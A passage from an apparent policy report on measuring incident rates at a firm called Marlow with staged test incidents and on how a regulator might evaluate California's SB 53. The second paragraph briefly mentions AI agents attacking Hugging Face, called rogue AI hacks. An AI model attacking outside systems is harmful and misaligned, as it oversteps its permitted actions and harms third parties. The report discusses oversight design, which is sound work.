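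Reported incidents at Marlow doubled from 6 in the first year to 12 in the second, but actual incidents probably became less common. Each year, Marlow also staged 20 incidents, such as a tester posing as a child who mentions abuse, to see how many its staff would report. They reported 30% in the first year and 80% in the second. If they reported real incidents at the same rates, there were about 20 in the first year (6 ÷ 0.3) and 15 in the second (12 ÷ 0.8). The board should treat this as a rough estimate because the numbers are so small.

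The count should include incidents that the law doesn't require anyone to report. A regulator that counted only legally reportable incidents would have missed the most prominent one of the year, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that State Senator Scott Wiener considers the law's narrower scope a mistake.

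Marlow's figures can't show that the law caused the improvement. The firm might have hired a better safety lead or had a less demanding client. To find out, a regulator could collect the same six numbers from 50 firms that the law covers and 50 similar firms that it doesn't, starting at least a year before the law takes effect. The regulator should stage some of the incidents itself, without warning, because firms have a reason to make their own tests easy if they know how the regulator will judge them.
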